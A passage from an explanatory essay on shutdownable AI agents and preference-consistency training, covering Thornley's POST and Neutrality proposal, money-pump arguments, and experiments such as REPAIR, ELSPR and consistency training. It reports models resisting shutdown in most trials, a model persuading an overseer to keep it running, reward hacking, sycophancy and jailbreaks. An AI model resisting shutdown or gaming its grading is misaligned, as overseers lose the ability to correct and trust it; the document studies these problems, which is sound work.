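Thorstad also finds the evidence from current models weak. Schlatter and colleagues told 13 models, partway through a list of maths problems, that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to comply lowered this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Thorstad points out that nothing harmful was at stake and that researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by giving clearer instructions. Thornley's proposal, however, is meant for future agents that have the wrong goals and may not follow instructions.

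### Leaving the odds alone

Thornley proposes training agents to have "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", or POST, where a trajectory is a complete run of an agent, up to its shutdown. The speech-writing agent would prefer a 4-point early draft to a 3-point early draft, and a 9-point late draft to an 8-point late draft. It would choose at random between any early draft and any late draft.

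This need not make the agent resist shutdown half the time, because outside training an agent rarely chooses between one certain length and another. Almost anything it does leaves some chance of each. Thornley proves that POST, together with some further conditions, implies a rule for such cases, called Neutrality. If two gambles could lead to the same lengths, and one is better for at least one length and no worse for any, the agent always chooses that one. In the speech example, leaving the odds alone gives 4 points instead of 3 if shutdown comes early, and 9 instead of 8 if it comes late, so the agent leaves them alone even though this lowers its expected score by half a point.

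In a stronger version, the agent maximises expected utility while treating the probability of each run length as fixed. Thornley notes that its preferences are then complete in deployment. The gaps appear only when the agent can choose exactly how long to run, as it does in training. This hardly depends on what the agent values at each length, so even one that valued only paperclips would have no reason to spend resources on running longer.

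Two of the conditions behind this result may not hold. The first is that an agent with no preference between two outcomes won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman et al., 2024) compares an agent that breaks this condition to someone who chooses to settle a matter by tossing a coin and then pays to bias the coin. That would be odd, and training for competence would probably discourage it. The second is that resisting shutdown always requires the agent to give something up. If the speech-writing agent could change the odds without giving anything up, Neutrality would not forbid it from doing so, and a very capable agent might find ways of resisting that require giving up almost nothing.

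The agent may also be less useful. It gives up half a point on the speech, and it might neglect any precaution whose only benefit is to keep it running. Thornley argues that such agents would still be useful, since a person who was sure they couldn't affect their risk of dying would still have plenty of reasons to work. Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance, and that knowing how much agents will resist shutdown would help developers judge whether the loss is worthwhile.

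### A money pump for gaps

An agent with preferential gaps can end up worse off through trades even if its preferences contain no cycle. Suppose it holds A+, which it prefers to A, and has a preferential gap between B and both A+ and A.

1. A trader offers B for A+. The agent has no preference, so it may accept.
2. The trader then offers A for B. Again the agent has no preference, so it may accept.

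The agent has swapped A+ for A, which it considers worse. If it decides each trade by tossing a coin, this happens a quarter of the time. An agent that is indifferent between A+ and B, and prefers A+ to A, would be safe because it also prefers B to A and will refuse the second trade.

Unlike the money pump against cycles, the one against missing preferences relies on trades that the agent's preferences permit but don't require, so the agent can protect itself by choosing carefully among them. Thornley proposes a way to do this, the Caprice Rule, in a comment on Wentworth and Lorell's essay *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). The rule treats an agent with missing preferences as having several utility functions. The agent must not make a series of trades if another available series would end at least as well according to every function and better according to at least one. It chooses at random among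 the remaining series.

In the example, A is worse than A+, which the agent could have kept, so the rule allows the agent to end with A+ or B but not A. Once it has accepted B, it must refuse A. Unlike a resolute agent with cyclic preferences, it doesn't act against any preference by refusing, because it doesn't prefer A to B.

The refusal does depend on the past, since an agent that had started with B would have been free to accept A. Gustafsson considers it irrational for preferences to depend on what has already happened. Thornley replies that a developer only needs to know whether it is possible to build an agent that makes a plan and sticks to it, and it clearly is. The agent also has to remember what it turned down.

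Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves that a similar rule works in general. The agent rules out any plan that is worse than another available plan, or that was worse than another at an earlier stage, and chooses freely among the rest. An agent that follows this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain that it could foresee. The proof allows for uncertainty about events and for decision problems of any finite size.

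Even without a trader, missing preferences cause a problem under uncertainty. Suppose an agent prefers one option to another exactly when two utility functions both rank it higher. Ham scores 3 on the first function and 0 on the second, olives score 0 and 3, and tomato scores 1 on both. The agent prefers neither ham nor olives to tomato. But an even chance of ham or olives averages 1.5 on both functions, so the agent prefers that gamble to tomato. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman, 2023) shows that if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of options, one can't rule out such cases and also keep the standard independence axiom.

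### Whether the agent would fill its gaps

Wentworth and Lorell argue that an agent with gaps in its preferences would do better, by its own standards, if it filled them. They imagine two people, David and John, who share a pizza and act as one agent, swapping toppings only if both agree.

| Topping | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |

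John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni, so they can get stuck with mushroom. Suppose that in 100 cases they have mushroom and are offered anchovy, and in 200 cases they have anchovy and are offered pepperoni. In advance, John promises never to veto the first trade, and David promises not to veto the second in a randomly chosen half of the cases. They end up with 200 anchovy pizzas and 100 pepperoni, which both prefer to the 200 anchovy and 100 mushroom they would otherwise have had.

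Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with gaps in their preferences have a reason to commit themselves to more complete ones. If so, a developer can't rely on gaps to keep an agent from resisting shutdown. Wentworth and Lorell present their argument as a sketch. It assumes, among other things, that the agent looks ahead when it makes the commitment but not when it trades.

Thornley answers that the veto causes the loss, not the missing preferences. An agent that follows the Caprice Rule and foresees both offers will swap mushroom for anchovy without any contract, and may then keep the anchovy or swap it for pepperoni. Wentworth objects that real agents don't know which offers are coming. Thornley replies that they can estimate the chances of each offer and treat each choice as a gamble, and that a loss the agent couldn't foresee gives it no reason to change its preferences.

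The 300 cases show a drawback of that reply. If the agent applies the Caprice Rule to its whole policy in advance, it can't refuse both swaps, since the contract is better for both people. Every policy that the rule allows always accepts at least one of the two swaps, and by Thornley's own definition, an agent that always makes a swap prefers what it gets. A participant in the online discussion similarly objects that the rule gradually completes the agent's preferences. Thornley accepts that this can happen, but says it might take a very long time or never finish. He also concedes that the agent would be indifferent to completing its preferences, so they would give it no reason to resist a process that filled the gaps.

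Petersen discusses this worry under the name "trammelling". A hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water picks one at random and walks towards it. From then on we can predict where it will end up, but its choice was still arbitrary. Petersen also proves that when an agent meets options it had never considered, it will always leave its preferences among some options incomplete.

This is less reassuring when the choice is between shutdown times. Suppose an agent turns down a guaranteed early shutdown with a 7-point draft and continues. If someone then offers an early shutdown with a 6-point draft, the Caprice Rule requires the agent to refuse, because it has already turned down a better offer. The agent's first choice was arbitrary, but it will now reliably refuse the person who wants to shut it down. Thornley would have to argue that agents in deployment almost never face choices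 with such certain outcomes.

Whether training would fill the gaps depends on which trades are common. Thornley considers an agent that can't see ahead and chooses A with probability p and B otherwise. Half the time, choosing A means missing a later chance of something better than A. The other half, choosing B means missing something better than B. The chance of a mistake is

0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5,

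whatever p is, so giving the agent a fixed preference between A and B wouldn't help. If one kind of case were more common, it would help, and ordinary training could then push the agent towards that preference.

### Training agents to choose at random

Thornley and colleagues first trained agents in small grids. Each agent moves around collecting coins until its time runs out, and it can press a button to get more time. In their main example, the agent has four moves, or eight if it presses the button, and it needs the extra moves to reach the most valuable coin.

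The agent plays the same grid many times in a row. It can't remember earlier runs or tell how many there have been. In run number i, collecting a coin of value c earns

reward = λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where N is the number of earlier runs in the series with the same length, k is the number of possible lengths, m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. Dividing by m makes the best short run and the best long run worth the same. The first factor makes a length less rewarding the more often the agent has already chosen it.

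Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the first two runs were both long. In the third run, N is 2 for a long run and 0 for a short one, and (i − 1)/k is 1. The reward for a perfect long run is therefore 0.9¹ = 0.90, and for a perfect short run it is 0.9⁻¹ ≈ 1.11. An agent that remembered the earlier runs could alternate between lengths, but one that doesn't remember them does best by choosing each length with equal probability and then collecting as much as it can. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy that maximises this reward does this.

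They score agents on two measures:

- Usefulness is the share of the available coins that an agent collects, given the length it chose.
- Neutrality is the entropy of the lengths, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each length. With two lengths it is 1 for an even split, 0.47 for a 90–10 split, and 0 if the agent always chooses the same length.

In the main grid, ten agents trained with an ordinary reward averaged 0.199 for neutrality and 0.936 for usefulness. Ten agents trained with the new reward averaged 0.995 for neutrality and 0.900 for usefulness, and learned to collect coins about as quickly as the first ten.

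The usefulness score leaves out some of the points an agent gives up. An agent that takes the 2-point coin in a short run counts as fully useful, even though it could have pressed the button and taken the 3-point coin. If it splits its runs evenly between short and long, it collects 2.5 points on average instead of 3. This is deliberate, because rewarding total points would teach the agent to prefer long runs.

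Outside a grid, a developer may not know the best possible result for each length, and so may not know m. Thornley and colleagues therefore left out the division by m and varied the value of one coin while keeping the other at 1. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 when the varied coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. That is a loose standard, since an agent can score 0.5 while choosing one length 89% of the time.

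### From grids to language models

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to neural networks that had to play grids they had never seen. The networks were trained with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C. They also trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, on written descriptions of similar choices. A later version of the paper replaced this model with two larger ones and gave them office tasks. In one question, a policy memo could score 7 or 6 by the normal shutdown time, and 10 or 8 if the model asked for more time. The table shows results on new grids and questions.

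| System | Neutrality, comparison | Neutrality, new reward | Usefulness, comparison | Usefulness, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained with PPO | 0.000 | 0.747 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| Network trained with A2C | 0.000 | 0.769 | 0.635 | 0.742 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.000 | 0.966 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.009 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.709 | 0.999 | 0.944 | 1.000 |

Each of the first three systems is compared with the same system trained with an ordinary reward, and each of the last two with the model before the extra training.

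On grids not used in training, networks trained with the new reward collected a larger share of the coins available for the length they chose than networks trained with the ordinary reward. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random keeps a network from fitting its training grids too closely.

Choosing at random between certain lengths matters only as a way to stop models from giving things up to influence their shutdown. The first test of whether it does this let Llama 3.2 3B influence a human overseer to keep it running. The model did so on 91% of 100 questions after ordinary training, and on 47% after training with the new reward. A model that had only learned to answer at random would also have scored about 47%.

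The later test, a set of 500 questions that includes the speech example, rules out that explanation. After training, the average probability of paying to change the odds fell from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama 3.1. Random answering would have moved Llama's figure up towards 50%. The models had seen only outcomes that were certain in training, so this is evidence that what they learned carries over to gambles, as Thornley predicted.

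However, Llama may have learned something cruder than neutrality. In one set of control questions, changing the odds improved the work whether shutdown came early or late, so a neutral agent should have changed them. Qwen favoured doing so, but Llama remained reluctant, as if it had learned to avoid influencing shutdown in general. That might be safe, but it differs from the neutrality the theory describes.

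Neutrality also requires a model never to give anything up to change the odds, so a rate of 30% is much too high. If an agent had ten independent chances to resist and took each with a probability of 30%, it would resist at least once 97% of the time. Setting the temperature to 0 would help, because changing the odds was Qwen's most likely answer on only 0.6% of questions and was never Llama's. But the models would also stop choosing at random between short and long runs, so by Thornley's definition they would have preferences between the two. No one has yet tested the method on agents that carry out long tasks with tools.

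### What a forced choice would report

Standard tests would find a firm preference in an agent trained this way, even though it has none in Thornley's sense. In 1,000 test questions, Llama 3.2 3B chose the best short run 564 times and the best long run 436 times. A researcher using majority rule would conclude that the model prefers early shutdown, and a fair coin would produce a split this uneven less than once in 10,000 experiments.

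The agent would also appear to have preference cycles. Suppose a researcher asks it to choose among a late draft worth 9 points, a late draft worth 8, and an early draft worth 4.

| Pair | Probability of choosing the first |
|---|---|
| Late 9 against late 8 | 100% |
| Late 8 against early 4 | 50% |
| Early 4 against late 9 | 50% |

With one answer per pair, the choices form a cycle 25% of the time, the same rate as if the agent answered every question at random. Taking the majority of 20 answers to each question lowers the rate only to about 17%, and with more answers it rises back towards 25% because exact ties become rarer.

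More careful statistical methods would give other wrong answers. Under strong stochastic transitivity, an agent that always picks late 9 over late 8, and picks late 8 over early 4 half the time, should always pick late 9 over early 4. This agent does so only half the time, so its choice probabilities violate the condition by 50 percentage points. They only just satisfy the triangle inequality, with a total of exactly 2. A mixture of two rankings fits them perfectly, one with every late draft above every early one and the other the reverse. The method that Chawla and colleagues used might therefore report that the agent switches between preferring long runs and preferring short ones. A single utility function would have to place the early draft between the two late ones, suggesting that the agent would give up four or five points to shut down early.

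The small-improvement test avoids these mistakes. A researcher raises the value of the long run step by step and checks whether the agent chooses it more often. An indifferent agent would switch to the long run at the first improvement, while an agent with a gap would keep splitting its choices. Cullen and colleagues in effect ran this test on Llama 3.2 3B, because the long run paid 1 to 25 coins more than the short one, depending on the question. The model's choices stayed close to an even split throughout, with an average neutrality of 0.966. When two runs had the same length, the model never chose the one that paid less, so it wasn't ignoring the coins.

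## Training that changes how consistent a model's choices are

Training an agent to choose at random between shorter and longer runs deliberately leaves it without some preferences. Most other work on consistency is meant to make a model's choices fit together better. If those choices form a cycle, someone has to decide which preference to give up.

### Three ways to break one cycle

Suppose a model advising a school on how to spend a grant chooses a new playground over a bigger library 90% of the time, the library over a second fire escape 80% of the time, and the fire escape over the playground 55% of the time. Its majority choices form a cycle. The three probabilities add up to 2.25, more than any mixture of rankings can produce.

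As with the academic's three contracts, reversing any one of the preferences produces a ranking, and each repair puts a different option first. The last column shows how many of the model's original answers would fit the resulting ranking if someone asked about each pair equally often.

| Preference reversed | Resulting ranking | Original answers that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Fire escape over playground (55%) | Playground, library, fire escape | 72% |
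| Library over fire escape (80%) | Fire escape, playground, library | 55% |
| Playground over library (90%) | Library, fire escape, playground | 48% |

Reversing the weakest preference is the obvious choice because it contradicts the fewest answers. It may also correct a measurement error. If the 55% came from 20 answers, 11 of them favored the fire escape, and a fair coin would give at least 11 heads in 20 flips about 41% of the time.

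But if thousands of answers confirm the 55%, reversing the weakest preference is only a convention. A choice probability measures how reliably the model picks an option, not how much is at stake or whether the choice is good. Here the convention puts the fire escape last. A school that puts safety first would keep the 55% preference and reverse the 80% one. A developer could look up the right order for city populations, but to choose among these three rankings, they have to decide what the school should value.

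Another convention, which can give a different result, is to rank the options by how often they win overall. The playground wins 67.5% of its comparisons, the library 45% and the fire escape 37.5%, so here this gives the same ranking as reversing the weakest preference. But if the three probabilities had been 60%, 95% and 55%, the library would have ranked first, the playground second and the fire escape last, which reverses two of the three majority choices.

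### Teaching a model a repaired ranking

Liu and colleagues rank options by their wins in REPAIR, their method from 2024 for cleaning up the comparisons that a model learns from:

1. For each option, subtract its losses from its wins and divide by the number of comparisons it took part in.
2. Rank the options by this score.
3. Replace the original comparisons with the ones the ranking implies, leaving out pairs whose order is unknown.
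4. If desired, add reversed questions, which ask for the worse option instead of the better one.
5. Train the model on the result.

With 20 answers per pair, the playground would win 27 comparisons and lose 13, for a score of (27 − 13)/40 = 0.35. The library would score −0.10 and the fire escape −0.25. With only one answer per pair, each option would win once and lose once, so all three would score zero and there would be no ranking to train the model on.

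Liu and colleagues tested REPAIR on 14,800 human comparisons between summaries of the same text. The comparisons were already consistent, so they flipped 10% of them at random. REPAIR turned this noisy set into 30,900 comparisons without cycles. The researchers then trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on different versions of the data and tested it on 200 new texts.

| Training data | Agreement with people | Groups of five without a cycle | Same choice in both orders | Choice reverses with the question |
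|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 81.1% | 70.2% | 63.8% |
| Noisy comparisons | 70.3% | 91.9% | 88.4% | 61.0% |
| REPAIR | 70.1% | 95.4% | 91.2% | 60.8% |
| REPAIR with reversed questions | 69.7% | 95.2% | 90.5% | 87.9% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary training on the noisy comparisons alone, which raised the transitivity score by 10.8 points. REPAIR added another 3.5 points but did not improve agreement with people. It also doubled the amount of data, so removing cycles may not account for all of the extra gain.

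The gains carried over to new texts, but the model got no better at reversed questions until the researchers added them to the training data. A model can therefore learn to rank summaries consistently when asked which is better and still contradict itself when asked which is worse.

The random flips also made the repair easy, because REPAIR only had to recover the orderly set of human judgments behind the noisy comparisons. When a cycle comes from conflicting values, as the school's might, there may be no such order to recover.

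Liu and colleagues argue that more transitive models are also more useful for sorting. They had five models sort summaries by coherence through pairwise comparisons, and measured how well the models' rankings correlated with people's. Mistral-7B had the second-highest transitivity score but the lowest correlation, at 0.28. The correlations followed the models' agreement with people on single pairs much more closely than their transitivity. The test also compared different models, not the same model before and after REPAIR.

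### Leaving cycles out of a judge's training data

Developers often train a small judge to imitate a larger one, and the small judge can then pick up the larger one's cycles. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, tried to prevent this by filtering the training data. Their larger judge, Qwen2.5-Max, compared 14 language models' answers to the same questions. It judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted a pair as a tie if the order changed its choice.

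For each question, the filter finds groups of answers connected by cycles, meaning that following the teacher's preferences leads from any answer in the group to any other. Within each group, it counts each answer's wins. It keeps a judgment only if the favoured answer has more wins than the other.

Suppose A beats C, B beats A and D, C beats B, and D beats A and C. B and D have two wins each, and A and C have one each. The filter keeps B over A, D over A, and D over C. It drops B over D and A over C because each pair has equal wins, and C over B because B has more wins. The three remaining judgments contain no cycle.

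In the school's case, with one answer per pair, each option has one win, so ELSPR's filter would drop all three comparisons. This avoids teaching the small judge the cycle but doesn't teach it a ranking, so its choices among the three options would depend on whatever else it has learned. REPAIR teaches a model a full ranking wherever it can find one.

The filter kept about 80% of the data. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on it and tested the trained model on answers from seven other language models. They measured the share of answers that belong to a cycle, including cycles that contain ties. This measure gives much higher figures than counting cyclic triples, because a single cycle of three among seven answers involves 43% of them. The table shows averages over five collections of questions.

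| Judge | Answers that belong to a cycle |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B before training | 81.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Max, the teacher | 68.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B trained on all the comparisons | 59.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B trained after random removal of 20% | 60.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B trained after ELSPR | 46.7% |

Removing a random fifth of the data made no difference, so the improvement came from which comparisons the filter removed. The judges in this test had seen the questions during training, but not the answers. Yu and colleagues then tested each judge on all five collections, four of which were new to it. On average, 64.3% of answers were in a cycle for judges trained on all the comparisons, and 50.5% for judges trained on the filtered ones, so the effect extends to new questions. Some of the improvement may come from weaker position bias, because both the filter and the measure count choices that depend on the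 order of the answers as ties.

The filtered judges were hardly better at predicting what people prefer. Average agreement with human choices rose from 66.5% to 67.1%, a difference of about four questions out of 650.

### Training a model to ignore irrelevant cues

Another kind of training targets framing effects. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) describe sycophancy and jailbreaks as failures of consistency. A sycophantic model gives a different answer when the user has expressed an opinion. A jailbroken model helps with a harmful request that it would normally refuse, because the user has wrapped it in a story or role-play.

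Their main method comes from earlier work by Chua and colleagues:

1. Give the model a clean prompt, such as a multiple-choice question, and record its answer.
2. Add a cue that shouldn't matter, such as "I like answer A".
3. Train the model to give its original answer to the new prompt.

The model supplies the right answers, so nobody has to write them. A second method works on the model's internal activations instead of its words. It reduces the mean squared difference between the activations that the two prompts produce, measured over the text that both prompts end with. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) notes that researchers have also used consistency training to stop models from drifting out of an assigned persona.

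The table shows results for two of the five models that Irpan and colleagues tested. They trained separately against sycophancy and jailbreaks.

| Model and training | Resists a wrong suggestion | MMLU exam | Jailbreaks that succeed | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, before | 86.0% | 90.3% | 67.8% | 98.1% |
| Trained on its words | 89.2% | 89.1% | 2.9% | 73.1% |
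| Trained on its activity | 86.7% | 87.8% | 52.2% | 95.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B, before | 67.8% | 81.4% | 76.4% | 97.1% |
| Trained on its words | 79.5% | 82.3% | 11.0% | 89.4% |
| Trained on its activity | 80.1% | 83.3% | 56.3% | 100.0% |

The test questions came from different datasets than the training questions, and some of the jailbreaks were new, so the models had learned more than a set of answers. Accuracy on the exam changed by at most a few points. But Gemini became much more likely to refuse harmless requests that look harmful. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding examples of such requests to the training data would fix this.

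### When consistency makes a fault worse

The method assumes that the model behaves well on clean prompts. Irpan and colleagues kept only the jailbreak examples in which the model had refused the clean version of the request, and warn that training without this filter could make a model consistently unsafe.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, trained models to misbehave in particular ways and then applied seven kinds of consistency training, including the two that Irpan and colleagues used. The misbehavior included reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is graded, and emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one kind of bad advice starts to misbehave more widely. The table shows the average change in how often the models misbehaved, in percentage points.

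| Fault | Trained on words | Trained on activity |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 | +18.8 |

Across all seven methods, sycophancy decreased in only a quarter of 174 runs. Africa and Mani attribute the conflict with the earlier results to their models, which were already sycophantic and often gave sycophantic answers even to clean prompts. They suggest that consistency training suppresses behaviour that varies from prompt to prompt and strengthens behaviour that is stable.

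This is plausible because a model trained always to give its own most common response would stop flattering users if it had flattered them 40% of the time, and would always flatter them if it had done so 60% of the time. The methods that Africa and Mani tested are less direct, and part of their effect did not come from consistency. Simply training models on one of their own answers per prompt reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs and left sycophancy almost unchanged.

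Another, more worrying side effect was that models became more likely to comply with harmful requests. On a separate test of this, scores rose in 489 of 494 runs, from an average of 0.003 to 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Training a model to answer consistently across wordings can also make a preference cycle appear more often, as setting the temperature to 0 can. If training taught the school's adviser to always choose the option it now picks most often in each pair, its answers would form a cycle every time instead of about 41% of the time. To remove the cycle, training has to compare the model's answers across different pairs.

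### A general objective for consistency

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose an objective that can make such comparisons. Ordinary training scores each answer separately. They add a function φ that scores a set of related answers together, giving 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 if they are not. The model is then trained to maximise

L + λ × (average value of φ),

where L measures success at the ordinary training task and λ sets how much consistency counts. The method that Liao and colleagues used on judges of written rules, which rewarded agreement between separate and combined verdicts, fits this pattern.

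None of the eight case studies in *Position* concerns preference cycles, but the objective is easy to apply to them. Let φ be −1 when three answers form a cycle. For the school's adviser, the average value is −0.405. If a, b and c are the probabilities of the three preferences, the chance of a cycle is

abc + (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c).

With preferences of 90%, 80% and 55%, lowering the 55% by one percentage point reduces this chance by 0.70 points, compared with 0.45 points for the 80% and 0.35 for the 90%. Training moves a model in the direction that improves its score fastest, so it would mostly weaken the 55% preference for the fire escape over the playground. The objective therefore tends to reverse the weakest preference, even though nobody has decided that the fire escape should come last.

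Pres and colleagues do not think models should be perfectly consistent. They accept that too much consistency could make a model rigid in tasks where context matters, and that a model could satisfy φ with useless answers, for example by being so cautious that it never contradicts itself, so they keep L in the objective. They also discuss the worry that strong pressure for consistency could give a model a stable picture of itself, which might help it recognise when people are testing it. They think a model that describes itself reliably would still be easier to oversee.

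One of their examples avoids choosing a single ranking for everyone. The function φ can require the same answers for users who have stated the same values, but allow different answers for users whose values differ. The adviser could then rank the fire escape first for a school that had put safety first, and the playground first for one that hadn't. Each school would get a consistent ranking and would know that it was based on the values the school had stated.

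### Changing the description or the behaviour

When a model's description of itself doesn't match what it does, a developer can change either one. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for doing both. The model describes how it handles a class of requests and separately responds to a request from that class. A judge scores how well the two match. Training then adjusts the description, the behaviour or a weighted mixture of both.

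They first tested descriptions in a setting with exact answers. They taught a model to imitate 100 biased coins, each with its own probability of heads. For half of the coins, the model also learned to state that probability. For the other half, it saw only sequences of heads and tails. Consistency training on 40 coins from this second half rewarded the model when its stated probability fit its own simulated tosses.

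This training also improved the model's descriptions of the last ten coins, which were left out of it. On those coins, the R² between stated and simulated probabilities rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always stating the average. Teaching a model the true probabilities of the other 90 coins gave almost the same R² on these ten, 0.62.

In the second test, another model used the descriptions to predict refusals. Training on descriptions raised its accuracy from 36% to 92%. Training on behaviour instead cut the failure rate on a test of harmful requests from 15.0% to 0.5%, without much increase in refusals of harmless ones.

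Developers face the same choice with preferences. If a model says that safety matters most but recommends the playground, a developer can train it to recommend the fire escape or to say that it puts play first. Changing only how the model describes its priorities would leave any cycle in its choices intact, but users could at least learn about the cycle.

### Retraining on an assembly's choices

Mazeika and colleagues propose utility control, a method that gives a model new preferences from an outside source. They used data on the US population to simulate a citizen assembly and recorded how its members chose between pairs of outcomes. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to reproduce the distribution of these choices. If 70% of the assembly preferred one outcome, the model should choose it about 70% of the time.

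Training raised the model's agreement with the assembly's majority on test questions from 73.2% to 90.6%, removing about two thirds of the disagreement. The model's political bias also visibly decreased. Mazeika and colleagues call the method a simple baseline and hope that others will improve how well it generalises.

Training improved the model's agreement with a simulated assembly. No citizens deliberated, so we can't tell from this result whether the model moved closer to what a real assembly would decide. The result also concerns the model's answers to questions about preferences, and Zhou and Ackerman found that such answers may not affect how hard a model tries at other tasks.

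Utility control may not make choices more transitive either, because the model would also learn any cycle in the assembly's majority votes. To prevent this, a developer could fit a utility function to the assembly's votes and train the model on that function. But this would override some of the assembly's preferences, and the fitting method would determine which ones.

### Preference models that can represent a cycle

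Developers commonly train language models using a preference model, which predicts which of two answers people would prefer. The standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which ranks the answers even when people's judgments form a cycle.

Zhang and colleagues' General Preference Model can keep the cycle. As Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, describe it, the model gives each answer a short list of numbers, v, and compares answers i and j with the formula

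s(i, j) = vᵢᵀ W vⱼ.

W is a skew-symmetric matrix, so swapping its rows and columns changes the sign of every entry. This makes s(j, i) = −s(i, j), so if i is ahead of j, then j is behind i by the same amount. The logistic function then turns the score into a choice probability, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

Two numbers per answer are enough for a cycle of three. We can picture each answer as an arrow of length 1 pointing out from the centre of a circle. With W chosen to have entries 0, 1, −1 and 0, the score is the sine of the angle from the first arrow to the second:

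s(i, j) = sin(θⱼ − θᵢ).

If A is at 0°, B at 120° and C at 240°, the angles from A to B, B to C and C back to A are all 120°. The sine of 120° is 0.87, so the model predicts that people will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 70% of the time. Multiplying all the scores by 3 would raise each of these probabilities to 93%.

With two numbers per answer, the model can't represent three flawed answers that form a cycle and a fourth that beats all of them. An arrow beats only the arrows that lie less than half a circle ahead of it, and three arrows that form a cycle never fit into half a circle. Using more numbers per answer helps, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed number, there are cycles for which the model can't represent an answer that beats every member.

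### Splitting a preference into a ranking and a cycle

Huang and colleagues solve this problem by adding an ordinary score r to each answer:

s(i, j) = (rᵢ − rⱼ) + vᵢᵀ W vⱼ.

The first part can only produce a ranking, while the second can produce cycles. Because the second part is limited in size, an answer with a high enough r beats all the others, even if those others form cycles.

We can split the school adviser's preferences by hand in the same way. We first convert the probabilities to log-odds. The average of the three log-odds around the circle is the cyclic part, and the rest comes from differences in score.

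| Preference | Log-odds | Part from the scores | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground over library (90%) | 2.20 | 0.94 | 1.26 |
| Library over fire escape (80%) | 1.39 | 0.12 | 1.26 |
| Fire escape over playground (55%) | 0.20 | −1.06 | 1.26 |

The scores rank the playground first, the library second and the fire escape last, the same order that reversing the weakest preference gives. But they put the library only just ahead of the fire escape. Without the cyclic part, the adviser would choose the library 53% of the time instead of 80%, so nearly all of that preference comes from the cycle.

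The ranking and the cyclic part separate properly only if the lists of numbers average to zero, and in one of the trained models they averaged 0.13 and −0.51. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the cyclic part may therefore include some of the ranking.

The split model learned faster and ended up more accurate than the General Preference Model on artificial data that combined a cycle of three answers with a fourth that beat them all. The advantage was much smaller on RewardBench 2, which tests whether a preference model can recognise good answers to new questions. The table shows average accuracy for versions built on two language models.

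| Preference model | Built on Gemma 2B | Built on Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| General Preference Model, two numbers | 55.3% | 70.1% |
| General Preference Model, four numbers | 56.4% | 69.7% |
| Split model, two numbers and a score | 57.6% | 71.0% |
| Split model, four numbers and a score | 57.1% | 70.7% |

The General Preference Model did about as well as Bradley–Terry, so the ability to represent cycles hardly helped here. This is unsurprising because most of the test involves picking the best of four answers, and a cycle has no best answer. The split model led by about one point, but when Huang and colleagues removed minor design features, some of the removals changed the results by at least that much, and a few improved them.

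They also used the split model to train a language model to write better answers. The training started with only the ranking part and gradually added the cyclic part. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, the resulting model won 46.8% of its comparisons as judged by GPT-4-Turbo, against 40.9% for one trained with Bradley–Terry scores. These figures measure the quality of the model's answers, so we don't know whether its own choices contain more or fewer cycles.

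Since a cycle has no best answer, this kind of training aims for a Nash equilibrium, a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats more than half the time. If the school's adviser were trained this way on its own preferences, it would recommend the fire escape 53% of the time, the playground 40% and the library 7%. The playground loses only to the fire escape, and the fire escape loses only to the library, which the adviser would seldom recommend because the playground beats it heavily. The adviser would therefore recommend the fire escape most often if the developer kept the cycle, even though the fire escape comes last if the developer reverses the weakest preference.
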